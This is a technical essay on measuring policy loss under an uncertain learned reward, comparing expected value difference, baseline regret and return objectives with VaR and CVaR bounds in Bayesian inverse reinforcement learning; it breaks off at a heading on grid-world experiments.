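# Expected value difference and regret as measures of policy loss when the reward is uncertain

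## What policy loss means when the reward is unknown

Policy loss is the value an agent gives up by following one policy when a better one is available. If a programmer has specified the reward function exactly, the loss can be computed. Many agents instead learn the reward function from people's demonstrations or preferences, and a few demonstrations are usually compatible with many different reward functions. A bound on such an agent's loss has to account for all the plausible ones.

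Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a hospital robot that has learned from a nurse's demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. Before deploying the robot, people would want a high-confidence upper bound on how far its lifting falls short of the best lifting, judged by whatever the nurse was trying to achieve. If the bound is too high, the robot can ask for more demonstrations and try again. The bound depends on how performance is measured. One could compare the robot's lift with the best possible lift or with the nurse's, or measure how good the robot's lift is without comparing it to another.

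### Policies, returns and features

Researchers usually model such a task as a Markov decision process. The model has a set of states (the positions of robot and patient, say), a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action. It also has a distribution over starting states, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward function $R$ that assigns a number to each state. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the discounted sum of rewards that it earns on average:

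$$V^{\pi}_R = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

$V^*_R$ is the largest return that any policy can achieve under $R$, and a policy that achieves it is optimal for $R$.

Papers in this field commonly assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $R(s) = w^\top \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ lists the measurable properties of a state and $w$ lists how much each one matters. The features can be complicated functions of the state, so this assumption is less restrictive than it looks. The feature counts of a policy, $\Phi(\pi)$, are the expected discounted totals of each feature along the policy's path. The policy's return is then $V^{\pi}_R = w^\top \Phi(\pi)$, so once the feature counts are known, the return under any weights can be found with a single dot product.

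A robot that does not know the right reward weights may not know which policy is best. An invented version of the patient lift has two features, progress and jolting, and three possible policies. The fast lift has feature counts of 8 for progress and 2 for jolting, the gentle lift has 6 and 0.5, and the lift demonstrated by the nurse has 7 and 1. With weights of 0.7 on progress and −0.3 on jolting, the returns are 5.00 for the fast lift, 4.60 for the nurse's lift and 4.05 for the gentle lift. With weights of 0.3 on progress and −0.7 on jolting, the returns are 1.00, 1.40 and 1.45, so the fast lift goes from best to worst.

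### Why demonstrations leave the reward open

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that explains observed behaviour, but the answer is almost never unique. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) illustrates this with a four-state process. In state $s_1$, the expert's action leads back to $s_1$ with probability 0.4 and to $s_2$ or $s_3$ with probability 0.3 each. A high reward at any one of these three states would explain the action. The observer in this example already knows the expert's action in every state, so more demonstrations in the same environment would not settle which explanation is right.

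Ramachandran and Amir's response was to stop looking for a single answer and compute a probability distribution over rewards instead. Their method, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, starts from a prior distribution $P(R)$ and updates it on the demonstrations $D$ by Bayes' rule, $P(R \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R)\,P(R)$. The result is the reward posterior. To apply the rule one needs a model of how a person with reward $R$ would act, and the usual choice is the softmax:

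$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,b)}}$$

Here $Q^*_R(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally ever after. The rationality parameter $\beta$ expresses how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ the demonstrator acts at random. Suppose there are two actions and one is better by 0.1. With $\beta = 10$ the model expects the demonstrator to choose the better action about 73% of the time, and with $\beta = 50$ more than 99% of the time. A low $\beta$ therefore leaves room for rewards under which some of the demonstrated actions were mistakes, while a high $\beta$ all but rules those rewards out. (The notation varies. Brown and Niekum write $c$ for this parameter, and Ramachandran and Amir write $\alpha_X$.)

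The posterior has no known closed form for interesting problems, so a program draws samples from it by a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which moves through the space of possible weights and spends more time where the posterior is high. For each candidate, the program has to solve the decision process to get $Q^*_R$. This is slow, but it also gives the optimal return for every sampled reward. In practice, the robot's uncertainty is a long list of reward functions, each with a known $V^*_R$.

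### What to subtract

For each reward on the list, a policy has one return. Its loss under that reward is a reference value minus this return.

Brown and Niekum subtract it from the optimal return. They call the result the expected value difference, or EVD:

$$\mathrm{EVD}(\pi, R) = V^*_R - V^{\pi}_R$$

With a linear reward this is $w^\top(\Phi(\pi^*_R) - \Phi(\pi))$, where $\pi^*_R$ is the optimal policy for that reward. EVD is never negative, since no policy has a higher value than the optimal one. Ramachandran and Amir had already used a very similar policy loss, which takes the same difference at each state separately and combines the results with a norm, whereas EVD averages over the starting states.

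The alternative is to subtract from the return of the demonstrator, whose policy is $\pi_E$:

$$\mathrm{BR}(\pi, R) = V^{\pi_E}_R - V^{\pi}_R$$

This is baseline regret, which is negative when the learner outperforms the demonstrator. The name comes from Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, though they reverse the difference, subtracting the demonstrator's return from the learner's, and maximise it. Since a robot normally has a few demonstrated trajectories rather than the demonstrator's full policy, they estimate the demonstrator's feature counts by averaging over those trajectories. They also optimise the return objective, which uses $V^{\pi}_R$ directly, so the reference value is in effect zero.

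For the fast lift in the invented example, the figures are as follows.

| | Progress matters most (0.7, −0.3) | Jolting matters most (0.3, −0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal return | 5.00 | 1.45 |
| Demonstrator's return | 4.60 | 1.40 |
| Return of the fast lift | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| EVD of the fast lift | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Baseline regret of the fast lift | −0.40 | 0.40 |
| Demonstrator's gap | 0.40 | 0.05 |

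The last row is the demonstrator's gap, which is the optimal return minus the demonstrator's return. For every policy and every reward, EVD equals baseline regret plus this gap. The gap depends on the reward but not on the policy being evaluated. When the demonstrator is optimal for a given reward, the gap is zero and the two measures agree. But a demonstrator who is optimal for the true reward will usually not be optimal for all the other rewards in the posterior, so the two measures usually differ over the whole posterior.

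All these quantities depend on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every weight by a thousand leaves the optimal policy unchanged but makes the EVD a thousand times larger, so a bound on the EVD is meaningless without a fixed scale. Brown and Niekum fix the scale by requiring the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1, as both sets of weights for the lift do. This also gives $\beta$ a definite meaning, because doubling all the rewards has the same effect on the softmax as doubling $\beta$. It doesn't remove the ambiguity, because infinitely many normalised rewards can still share an optimal policy, and another policy can have a different EVD under each of them.

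Dividing the EVD by the optimal return also gives readable units. Brown (2020), in *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral dissertation that collects and extends this line of work, suggests this so that people can set a tolerance such as 5% of the best achievable return. The fast lift has a normalised EVD of 0% under one set of weights and 31% under the other. The ratio only makes sense when the optimal return is positive, so it doesn't work for tasks that have only penalties.

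### From many losses to one number

Each reward sampled from the posterior gives a policy a different loss, but a safety limit requires a single number. The average hides rare, very large losses, while the maximum may come from a reward that is very improbable under the posterior. Most work on this problem uses one of two measures from finance that fall between the average and the maximum.

Suppose ten sampled rewards give a policy these losses, in ascending order: 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 1.5, 4.0. The mean is 0.72. Value at risk (VaR) at level $\alpha$ is the smallest $z$ such that at least a share $\alpha$ of the losses are at most $z$. At $\alpha = 0.9$, that is the ninth loss, 1.5. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst $1 - \alpha$ share of cases. The worst tenth is a single loss, so the CVaR is 4.0. If that loss were 40 instead of 4, the VaR would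 still be 1.5, but the CVaR would rise to 40.

There is a small trap in computing CVaR from a list. A common definition says to average the losses at least as bad as the VaR, which in this case means averaging 1.5 and 4.0 to get 2.75. That is wrong, because those two losses make up a fifth of the cases and not a tenth. Brown and colleagues point out that the simple definition holds only for distributions in which no single value carries any probability of its own, and a list of samples is the opposite of that. They use a formula that works in general. Rewritten for losses $Z$, it is

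$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{\sigma} \left( \sigma + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\, Z - \sigma)\right] \right)$$

At $\sigma = 1.5$ this gives $1.5 + 10 \times 0.1 \times 2.5 = 4.0$, as it should. The formula also turns the search for the policy with the best CVaR into a linear program. Finding the policy with the best VaR is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general. This is why papers tend to use VaR to judge a fixed policy and CVaR to choose one.

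Ten samples also give little information about a one-in-ten event. Brown and Niekum therefore add a statistical confidence level to the VaR estimate. The percentage $\alpha$ sets how far into the tail to look, and $1 - \delta$ is the confidence that this point in the tail has been located from a finite number of samples. Neither accounts for the possibility that the posterior itself is wrong.

These papers use different sign conventions. Brown and Niekum measure losses, so high values are bad and a safe policy has a low VaR, whereas Brown and colleagues measure performance, so low values are bad and their method maximises VaR or CVaR. For the list of ten, Brown and Niekum's definition gives 1.5 and Brown and colleagues' would give −1.5, which means the same thing. Brown's dissertation uses both conventions in different chapters. Its chapter on video games uses a third, reporting a "0.05-VaR"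 of the return, where 0.05 marks the bad tail directly and a lower VaR means more risk. From here on, higher values mean greater losses.

### One word for two measures

The literature often calls EVD "regret", and with good reason. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, consider a user who cannot state a reward function precisely but can answer questions about it, so that the computer knows only a set of feasible rewards. They describe a policy by its visitation frequencies $f$, the discounted amount of time it spends on each combination of state and action. The return is then the product $r \cdot f$, and they define the regret of a policy under a reward $r$ as

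$$R(f, r) = \max_{g}\; r \cdot g - r \cdot f$$

where $g$ ranges over the visitation frequencies of every possible policy. But the largest value of $r \cdot g$ is just the optimal return $V^*_r$, and $r \cdot f$ is the return of the policy in question. So this regret is EVD, term for term. (Regan and Boutilier attach rewards to pairs of states and actions and Brown and Niekum attach them to states, which only affects the bookkeeping.)

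The two papers summarize this quantity differently. Regan and Boutilier take its largest value over all feasible rewards and look for the policy that minimizes it. They credit this criterion, minimax regret, to Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it. Brown and Niekum take a high quantile over a posterior, for a given policy. Either summary could be applied to Regan and Boutilier's regret or to Brown and Niekum's EVD. If regret means the shortfall from the optimum, choosing between "EVD" and "regret" therefore makes no difference.

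EVD and regret differ when regret means the shortfall from the demonstrator rather than from the optimal policy, and the same research group has used "regret" in both senses. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes normalised EVD as a measure of regret with respect to the human's unobserved reward, and offers percentage improvement over a baseline policy as a separate test of whether a robot has seen enough demonstrations. In Brown and colleagues' 2020 paper, the objective with "regret" in its name compares the learner with the demonstrator. The paper's discussion of earlier work distinguishes regret against the demonstrator from regret against the optimal policy, but its table comparing methods appears to credit Brown and Niekum's EVD method with a "baseline regret objective". If that reading is right, the label does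 not match the formula, because EVD does not include the demonstrator's return. "Baseline" may have been meant loosely, to cover any reference value.

In online learning, "regret" also means the total reward an agent forgoes over many rounds while it is still learning, but that sense does not apply here.

### The question Brown left open

The remaining dispute is over which reference value to use: the optimal return, the demonstrator's return, or zero. When evaluating a fixed policy, an engineer can fairly easily postpone this choice. Brown notes that the bounding method allows EVD to be replaced by any loss that depends only on a reward and a policy, so a cautious engineer could compute all three versions. When choosing a policy, the engineer has to pick one, because the optimiser needs a single objective.

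In section 9.4 of the dissertation, among the suggestions for future work, Brown observes that the robust optimisation method has two versions, one for the return and one for baseline regret, and that a third could use EVD. The chapters on performance bounds and on asking for further demonstrations had already measured loss by EVD. Would robust optimisation against EVD give different results from the other two versions?

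Subtracting a reference value does not change which policy is best on average. The reference value may vary with the reward, but it does not depend on the policy, so its average over the posterior is a constant. Ramachandran and Amir relied on this when they showed that the optimal policy for the mean reward also minimises the expected policy loss. The argument does not hold for the tail, because the reference value affects which rewards fall there. The gentle lift earns its lowest return, 1.45, under the weights that penalise jolting most, but it is also the best lift available under those weights, so its EVD is zero. Its largest EVD, 0.95, occurs under the other weights, where its return is higher, at 4.05. A method that guards against low returns would therefore focus on different rewards from one that guards against high EVD.

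## How the reference value changes which policy is chosen

All three measures have the same form:

$$L_b(\pi, R) = b(R) - V^{\pi}_R$$

The reference value $b(R)$ is $V^*_R$ for EVD, $V^{\pi_E}_R$ for baseline regret and 0 for the return objective, whose loss is the negative of the return. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, use a similar formula for infrastructure planning. They define the regret of a decision in a future scenario as its cost in that scenario minus a reference cost for the scenario. The reference is usually the lowest cost that any available decision would have had, but they also consider the mean and the median.

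The posterior average of the loss is $\mathbb{E}[b(R)] - \mathbb{E}[V^{\pi}_R]$. The reference term $\mathbb{E}[b(R)]$ is the same for every policy, so all three measures lead to the same policy. A maximum or a CVaR does not separate into two terms like this, so the reference can affect which policy is chosen.

### An example with three policies

Suppose rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ each have posterior probability 1/2, and a robot can follow policy A, B or C. The best available return is 12 under $R_1$ (from B) and 5 under $R_2$ (from A).

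| | Return under $R_1$ | Return under $R_2$ | Average return | Worst return | Largest baseline regret | Largest EVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| B | 12 | 3 | 7.5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 6 | 4 | −1 | 4 |
| Demonstrator | 7 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

The three worst-case objectives each choose a different policy: A has the best worst-case return, C has the smallest worst-case baseline regret, and B has the smallest worst-case EVD. B is also best on average.

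Every policy has a low return under $R_2$, so the comparison of worst returns depends only on $R_2$, where A is ahead, and ignores the 7 points that A gives up under $R_1$. EVD counts those points and ranks A last, because the wrong choice can lose 7 points under $R_1$ and only 2 under $R_2$. Baseline regret favours C because C beats the demonstrator by 1 point under both rewards, while B only ties with the demonstrator under $R_2$.

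Anderson and Zachary describe an extreme version of what happens with A, in which one scenario is a disaster whatever the planner does. The minimax-cost choice then depends only on that scenario, even when the decision makes almost no difference there. They count this in favour of regret. On randomly generated problems with two scenarios and three decisions, they also found that minimax regret gave a slightly lower average cost than minimax cost (0.329 against 0.343).

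With two equally likely rewards, CVaR equals the larger loss for every $\alpha$ of at least 0.5. Below that, it is a weighted average of the two losses, with weight $0.5/(1-\alpha)$ on the larger one. B is the best policy on all three measures until $\alpha$ reaches about 0.36, when A becomes best on return. C becomes best on baseline regret at 0.375, and B stays best on EVD at every level. So the same policy is best on all three measures when the user is only mildly cautious, but a different policy is best on each at the levels people use for safety, such as 0.9 or 0.95.

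There is another way to write CVaR that makes it easier to see why the reference matters. Herdegen and Munari (2023), in *An elementary proof of the dual representation of Expected Shortfall*, express CVaR, which also goes by the name expected shortfall, as a "robust expectation". For a list of sampled rewards with probabilities $p_i$ and losses $Z_i$, it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{q} \sum_i q_i Z_i \quad \text{with} \quad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{p_i}{1-\alpha}, \;\; \sum_i q_i = 1$$

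CVaR is the average loss after an adversary has changed the probabilities of the rewards to make that average as large as possible, without multiplying any probability by more than $1/(1-\alpha)$. At $\alpha = 0$ the adversary can change nothing, and CVaR is the ordinary average. At $\alpha = 0.95$ the adversary can make a reward up to 20 times as probable. For any fixed choice of changed probabilities $q$, the average reference value is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is chosen, just as with the posterior average. The reference matters under CVaR because the adversary chooses $q$ based on the losses, which depend on the reference.

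### Mixtures of policies

We can test whether the disagreement depends on having only three options by also letting the robot toss a weighted coin, following B with probability $x$ and A otherwise. Brown and colleagues allow randomised policies like this, since their linear program chooses how often the agent takes each action in each state.

The mixture earns $5 + 7x$ under $R_1$ and $5 - 2x$ under $R_2$.

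- The worst return is $5 - 2x$, which is highest at $x = 0$.
- The baseline regrets are $2 - 7x$ and $-2 + 2x$. The larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at $x = 4/9$, and both are then about −1.11.
- The EVDs are $7 - 7x$ and $2x$, which are equal at $x = 7/9$, where both are about 1.56.

The average return is still highest at $x = 1$, so the objectives still select different policies, but these now differ only in the value of $x$. C is no longer a sensible choice under any of the objectives, because the mixture with $x = 4/9$ earns 8.11 and 4.11 under the two rewards, more than C earns in each case.

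These figures are averages over the coin toss. *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2014) also scores randomised choices by expected regret, in a game between an optimiser and an adversary. With $x = 7/9$, the coin selects A with probability 2/9, and the robot then loses 7 under $R_1$. B alone never loses more than 2, so it is the better choice for someone who needs to limit the loss of the policy the robot actually follows.

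### Adding a policy that no one chooses

EVD also depends on which other policies are available. Suppose the robot cannot mix, and it gains a fourth option, D, which earns 2 under $R_1$ and 12 under $R_2$. The best return under $R_2$ rises from 5 to 12. The largest EVD is now 7 for A, 8 for C, 9 for B and 10 for D, so minimizing the largest EVD now selects A instead of B, even though D comes last. The other two objectives lead to the same policies as before, because their reference values, zero and the demonstrator's return, do not depend on D.

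Anderson and Zachary prove that if a decision is the single cheapest one in some scenario, adding a suitable extra option can make it the minimax-regret choice. They also show that, with at least three decisions, any rule that minimises a continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets has this weakness unless it is equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. CVaR of EVD is such a function, so it has the weakness at every $\alpha$ above zero.

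They worry that firms bidding for public projects could exploit this by submitting proposals they don't expect to win. For a robot, the extra option would more likely be a new action or a newly discovered route, and it isn't obvious that the choice should stay the same in that case. D shows that much more was achievable under $R_2$ than any of the first three policies achieved, so B's shortfall under $R_2$ is larger than it had seemed.

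### Where growing doubt pulls the policy

The posterior may itself be wrong, and the effect of that error also depends on which of the three references is used. *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization* (Bitar, 2024) considers a decision $x$ whose cost is $w^\top x$, where the uncertain weights $w$ can have any distribution within type-1 Wasserstein distance $r$ of a nominal one. (This distance is roughly the average amount the weights must move to turn one distribution into the other.) The worst-case expected cost is the nominal expected cost plus a penalty proportional to the size of $x$. The worst-case expected regret is the nominal expected regret plus a penalty proportional to the distance from $x$ to the farthest feasible decision.

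A policy's feature counts play the role of $x$, so the penalties for the return objective and for EVD are

$$r\,\|\Phi(\pi)\|_* \qquad \text{and} \qquad r\,\sup_{\pi'} \|\Phi(\pi) - \Phi(\pi')\|_*$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the norm dual to the one that measures the weights. Bitar does not discuss demonstrators, but putting the difference $\Phi(\pi) - \Phi(\pi_E)$ into the formula for cost gives a third penalty, $r\,\|\Phi(\pi) - \Phi(\pi_E)\|_*$, for baseline regret. As $r$ grows, the return objective therefore favours policies with small feature counts, EVD favours policies near the middle of what is feasible, and baseline regret favours policies close to the demonstrator's.

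In the patient-lifting example, the feature counts were (8, 2) for the fast lift, (6, 0.5) for the gentle lift and (7, 1) for the nurse's. If the size of a weight vector is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, the dual norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. In this norm, the gentle lift is the closest to zero. The nurse's lift is the most central, since it is within 1 of both the others while they are 2 apart. With a large enough $r$, the return objective would lead to the gentle lift and the other two objectives to the nurse's.

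The comparison is loose because the set of distributions includes weights of any size, whereas Brown normalises the weights. For EVD, Bitar shows that minimising CVaR instead of the average gives the same penalty multiplied by $1/(1-\alpha)$.

### How far apart EVD and baseline regret can be

If $G(R)$ is the demonstrator's gap, then $\mathrm{EVD}(\pi, R) = G(R) + \mathrm{BR}(\pi, R)$ for every policy and reward. In the example, the gap is 5 under $R_1$ and 2 under $R_2$. The bounds below are derived from this identity and three standard properties of CVaR, not taken from a published comparison of the two objectives.

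The first property is monotonicity, which means that if no loss goes down, CVaR does not go down. The second is that adding a constant to every loss adds the same constant to CVaR. The third is subadditivity, which means that $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X + Y) \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) + \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Y)$. This holds because an adversary who chooses one $q$ for the sum can't do more damage than one who chooses the worst $q$ for $X$ and the worst $q$ for $Y$ separately. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* gives a proof that also covers distributions with jumps, such as a list of samples.

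The gap is never negative, so EVD is at least as large as baseline regret under every reward. Monotonicity and subadditivity then give

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\mathrm{BR}(\pi)) \;\le\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\mathrm{EVD}(\pi)) \;\le\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\mathrm{BR}(\pi)) + \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)$$

At $\alpha \ge 0.5$ the three quantities are −1, 4 and 4 for policy C, and 0, 2 and 5 for policy B. The left-hand inequality can fail in practice. If the demonstrator's return is estimated from a few lucky trajectories, the estimate can exceed the optimal return, which makes the estimated gap negative.

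Now let $\pi_1$ be the policy that minimises CVaR of baseline regret and $\pi_2$ the policy that minimises CVaR of EVD. Then

$$\begin{aligned} \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\mathrm{EVD}(\pi_1)) &\le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\mathrm{BR}(\pi_1)) + \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) \\ &\le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\mathrm{BR}(\pi_2)) + \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) \\ &\le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\mathrm{EVD}(\pi_2)) + \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) \end{aligned}$$

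The middle step holds because $\pi_1$ is the best policy for baseline regret. Optimising baseline regret therefore gives a policy whose CVaR of EVD exceeds the lowest possible value by at most the CVaR of the gap. In the example, the largest EVD is 4 for C and 2 for B, so the excess is 2, which is within the bound of 5.

The bound is loose. If the gap has the same value $g$ under every reward in the posterior, then CVaR of EVD equals CVaR of baseline regret plus $g$ for every policy. The two objectives therefore rank all policies identically, however large $g$ is, but the bound allows an excess of $g$.

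A better bound comes from using subadditivity a second time, on $\mathrm{BR} = \mathrm{EVD} + (-G)$. This gives $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\mathrm{EVD}(\pi)) \ge \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\mathrm{BR}(\pi)) - \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(-G)$, and repeating the argument above with this as the last step limits the excess to

$$S_\alpha = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) + \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(-G)$$

The first term is the average gap in the $1-\alpha$ share of the posterior where the demonstrator is furthest from optimal. The second term is minus the average gap in the $1-\alpha$ share where the demonstrator is closest to optimal. $S_\alpha$ therefore measures how much the gap varies. In the example, it is $5 - 2 = 3$. It is zero when the gap is constant. It is also zero at $\alpha = 0$, which agrees with the earlier result for averages. The same limit applies to the baseline regret of a policy chosen for its EVD.

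The two objectives therefore agree when the demonstrator falls short of optimal by the same amount under every plausible reward. They can disagree only if the demonstrator is nearly optimal under some plausible rewards and far from optimal under others. A high rationality parameter should reduce this variation, because the posterior then gives little probability to rewards under which the demonstrated actions were bad mistakes. But demonstrations that start from only a few states may do little to constrain the demonstrator's shortfall in other states.

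Computing $S_\alpha$ takes little compute once the reward samples and their optimal returns are available. An engineer could calculate it before optimising anything, and if it is small, the choice between EVD and baseline regret hardly matters for that task. The objectives can still agree when $S_\alpha$ is large. For example, if B earned 6 instead of 3 under $R_2$, it would be the best policy on every measure, although the gap would still vary from 5 to 3.

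The argument works for any two references, with their difference in place of $G$. For EVD and the return objective, that difference is the optimal return, which varies by 7 in the example. Policy A has the best worst-case return, but its largest EVD is 5 above the minimum over policies. Brown and colleagues also consider objectives that weight the average by $\lambda$ and CVaR by $1-\lambda$. The average ranks policies the same way under either reference, so the limit on the excess for these objectives shrinks to $(1-\lambda)S_\alpha$.

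VaR is different because, as Herdegen and Munari note, it is not subadditive. Take ten equally likely rewards and $\alpha = 0.9$. Suppose a policy's baseline regret is 10 under the first reward and 0 under the rest, while the demonstrator's gap is 10 under the second reward and 0 under the rest. Each has a VaR of 0, but the EVD is 10 under two of the ten rewards, so its VaR is 10. Low VaRs for baseline regret and the gap therefore do not guarantee a low VaR for EVD at the same level, but they do give a bound at a lower level. Each quantity exceeds its 0.95-VaR with probability at most 5%, so at least one of them does with probability at most 10%. This makes the sum of the two 0.95-VaRs an upper bound on the 0.90-VaR of EVD.

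## The case for expected value difference in high-confidence bounds

Brown and Niekum chose EVD partly because researchers had used it for years to compare inverse reinforcement learning algorithms. Ramachandran and Amir reported the policy loss of their method on random decision processes with 10 to 1,000 states. Levine, Popović and Koltun called their score the "expected value difference" in their 2011 paper, *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*. They found the best policy for the reward an algorithm had learned, then calculated how much less that policy earned under the true reward than the true policy did.

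In the same year, Choi and Kim measured both this difference and the distance between the learned and true reward weights in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The two measures sometimes ranked methods in opposite order. In 24 by 24 grid worlds with 36 features, maximum margin planning came much closer to the true weights than one version of Choi and Kim's method (an error of 0.85 against 4.45), but its policy lost 10.74 in value, while theirs lost 0.13. This can happen because very different weights can lead to the same behaviour, and a small error in the weights can change behaviour a lot. This is a good reason to measure what a policy earns instead of how well an algorithm has recovered the reward, whichever reference value the policy is compared with.

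These experimenters had made up the true reward themselves, so they could calculate the score exactly. A robot that learns from a nurse doesn't know the true reward, but Brown and Niekum showed how it could still bound the score.

### Why compare with the optimum

They also prefer EVD because it doesn't require complete demonstrations. Suppose the demonstrations show only fragments of the nurse's work, such as how she grips the patient at the start and how she sets him down at the end. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning can use these fragments because its likelihood has a separate factor for each state-action pair. But they aren't enough to estimate the nurse's return, which is a sum over a whole path. EVD doesn't need her return because it compares the robot's policy with the best policy for each sampled reward, which the program can calculate without a demonstration of that policy.

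The same reasoning applies to a nurse who makes mistakes. Her mistakes lower her return, so a robot compared with her has an easier standard to meet. EVD avoids this problem because it compares the robot with the optimal return under each reward, which her mistakes do not lower. Her mistakes can still distort the posterior, however, and make the bound too low if $\beta$ is too high.

Brown and Niekum also wanted the bound to cover every starting state. Their grid worlds have nine, and a single demonstration begins in only one of them. A return estimated from that demonstration is little evidence of how the demonstrator would do from the other eight, but the program can compute the optimal return from all nine. Levine and colleagues had already gone further, testing each learned reward in four new environments where the expert had never acted. EVD is still well defined there, even though there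 is no demonstrated path to compare with.

These are objections to using a demonstrator's return estimated from a few trajectories. They don't apply to the return objective, which, like EVD, needs no demonstrator trajectories and averages over all the starting states. EVD improves on the plain return by comparing it with the best achievable return, which shows, for example, that policy A gives up 7 points under $R_1$.

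Brown and Niekum did not claim that EVD was the only reasonable choice, and replacing it with another loss would change only one line of their algorithm.

### Computing the bound

The algorithm takes a policy, a set of demonstrations and values for $\beta$, $\alpha$ and $\delta$. It then works as follows.

1. Draw $N$ reward functions from the posterior and store the optimal return for each.
2. Compute the feature counts $\Phi(\pi)$ of the policy, which needs doing only once.
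3. For each sampled reward, compute the loss $Z_i = V^*_{R_i} - w_i^\top \Phi(\pi)$.
4. Sort the losses from smallest to largest.
5. Return the $k$-th loss.

Step 1 is where most of the work lies. Brown acknowledges that EVD costs more to compute than a comparison of feature counts, because it needs an optimal return for every sample, but the sampler has already found these while computing the likelihood. The saving disappears if a program can sample rewards without solving the decision process. (The dissertation's pseudocode for linear rewards has a slip in step 2: it computes the demonstrator's feature counts where the text calls for those of the policy under evaluation. A programmer who copied it literally would get a bound on the demonstrator's gap.)

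To choose $k$, start from the definition of VaR. If $\alpha = 0.95$ and the losses have a continuous distribution, each sampled loss has a 95% chance of falling below the true VaR. With 500 independent samples, the number that fall below it therefore follows a binomial distribution with mean 475 and standard deviation $\sqrt{500 \times 0.95 \times 0.05} \approx 4.87$. The obvious estimate of the VaR is the 475th loss, but it would be too low about half the time. To be more confident, the algorithm moves further up the list:

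$$k = \left\lceil N\alpha + z_{1-\delta}\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)} - \tfrac{1}{2} \right\rceil$$

A standard normal variable falls below $z_{1-\delta}$ with probability $1-\delta$. For $\delta = 0.05$, $z_{1-\delta}$ is 1.645, which gives $475 + 8.02 - 0.5 = 482.52$. This rounds up to $k = 483$, so the algorithm returns the 483rd of the 500 losses.

The formula uses a normal approximation. Brown's dissertation uses the binomial distribution itself, and its formula also returns the 483rd loss. The $k$-th loss is above the true VaR if at most $k-1$ samples fall below the VaR, and the probability of this is 94.4% for $k = 483$ and 96.6% for $k = 484$. The difference hardly matters in practice, but proving a 95% guarantee requires the 484th loss.

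A few samples can't support such a bound. Even the largest of $N$ losses is below the VaR with probability $\alpha^N$, so 95% confidence requires at least 59 samples when $\alpha = 0.95$ and at least 299 when $\alpha = 0.99$.

The calculation also assumes that the samples are independent, but successive samples from a Markov chain are not. Brown and Niekum ran their chain for 10,000 steps, threw away the first 100 and kept every 20th sample after that, which leaves about 495. This thinning was meant to reduce the correlation between samples, but some may remain. Suppose 500 correlated samples carry only as much information as 100 independent ones. The right choice from 100 would be the 99th, which corresponds to about the 495th of 500. The 483rd, which is the right choice from 500 independent samples, would then be too low, and you couldn't tell that from the output.

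The 95% confidence covers only sampling error. If the posterior is wrong because $\beta$ is too high or an important feature is missing, drawing more samples only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantile.

### A worst-case bound from feature counts

Brown and Niekum needed something to compare their bound with, and they derived it from earlier work by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng. It doesn't use a posterior. Assume that every feature lies between 0 and 1 and that the absolute values of the weights add up to 1. Then for any such weights,

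$$V^{\pi_E}_R - V^{\pi}_R = w^\top\left(\Phi(\pi_E) - \Phi(\pi)\right) \le \|w\|_1 \, \|\Phi(\pi_E) - \Phi(\pi)\|_\infty = \|\Phi(\pi_E) - \Phi(\pi)\|_\infty$$

The inequality is Hölder's. The last expression is the largest absolute difference in any single feature count, and an adversary can attain this value by putting all the weight on that feature with the right sign. Abbeel and Ng used the Euclidean length of the difference vector, which is never smaller than the largest absolute entry, so this bound is at least as tight.

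The left-hand side is baseline regret, since it compares the policy with the demonstrator. It equals EVD only if the demonstrator is optimal for the reward in question. The patient-lift example shows how the bound can be lower than EVD. Its feature counts go above 1, but they are totals along a path and the algebra is the same. The nurse's lift has feature counts of 7 for progress and 1 for jolting, and the fast lift has 8 and 2. Both counts differ by 1, so the bound for the fast lift is 1. Baseline regret reaches this bound when only jolting matters, with weights of 0 and −1. But under those weights the gentle lift earns −0.5 and the fast lift −2, so the EVD is 1.5. The worst-case bound is too low for EVD because the nurse is not optimal for that reward.

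In practice the robot also has to estimate the demonstrator's feature counts, and with few demonstrations the estimate can be poor.

### Two hundred grid worlds

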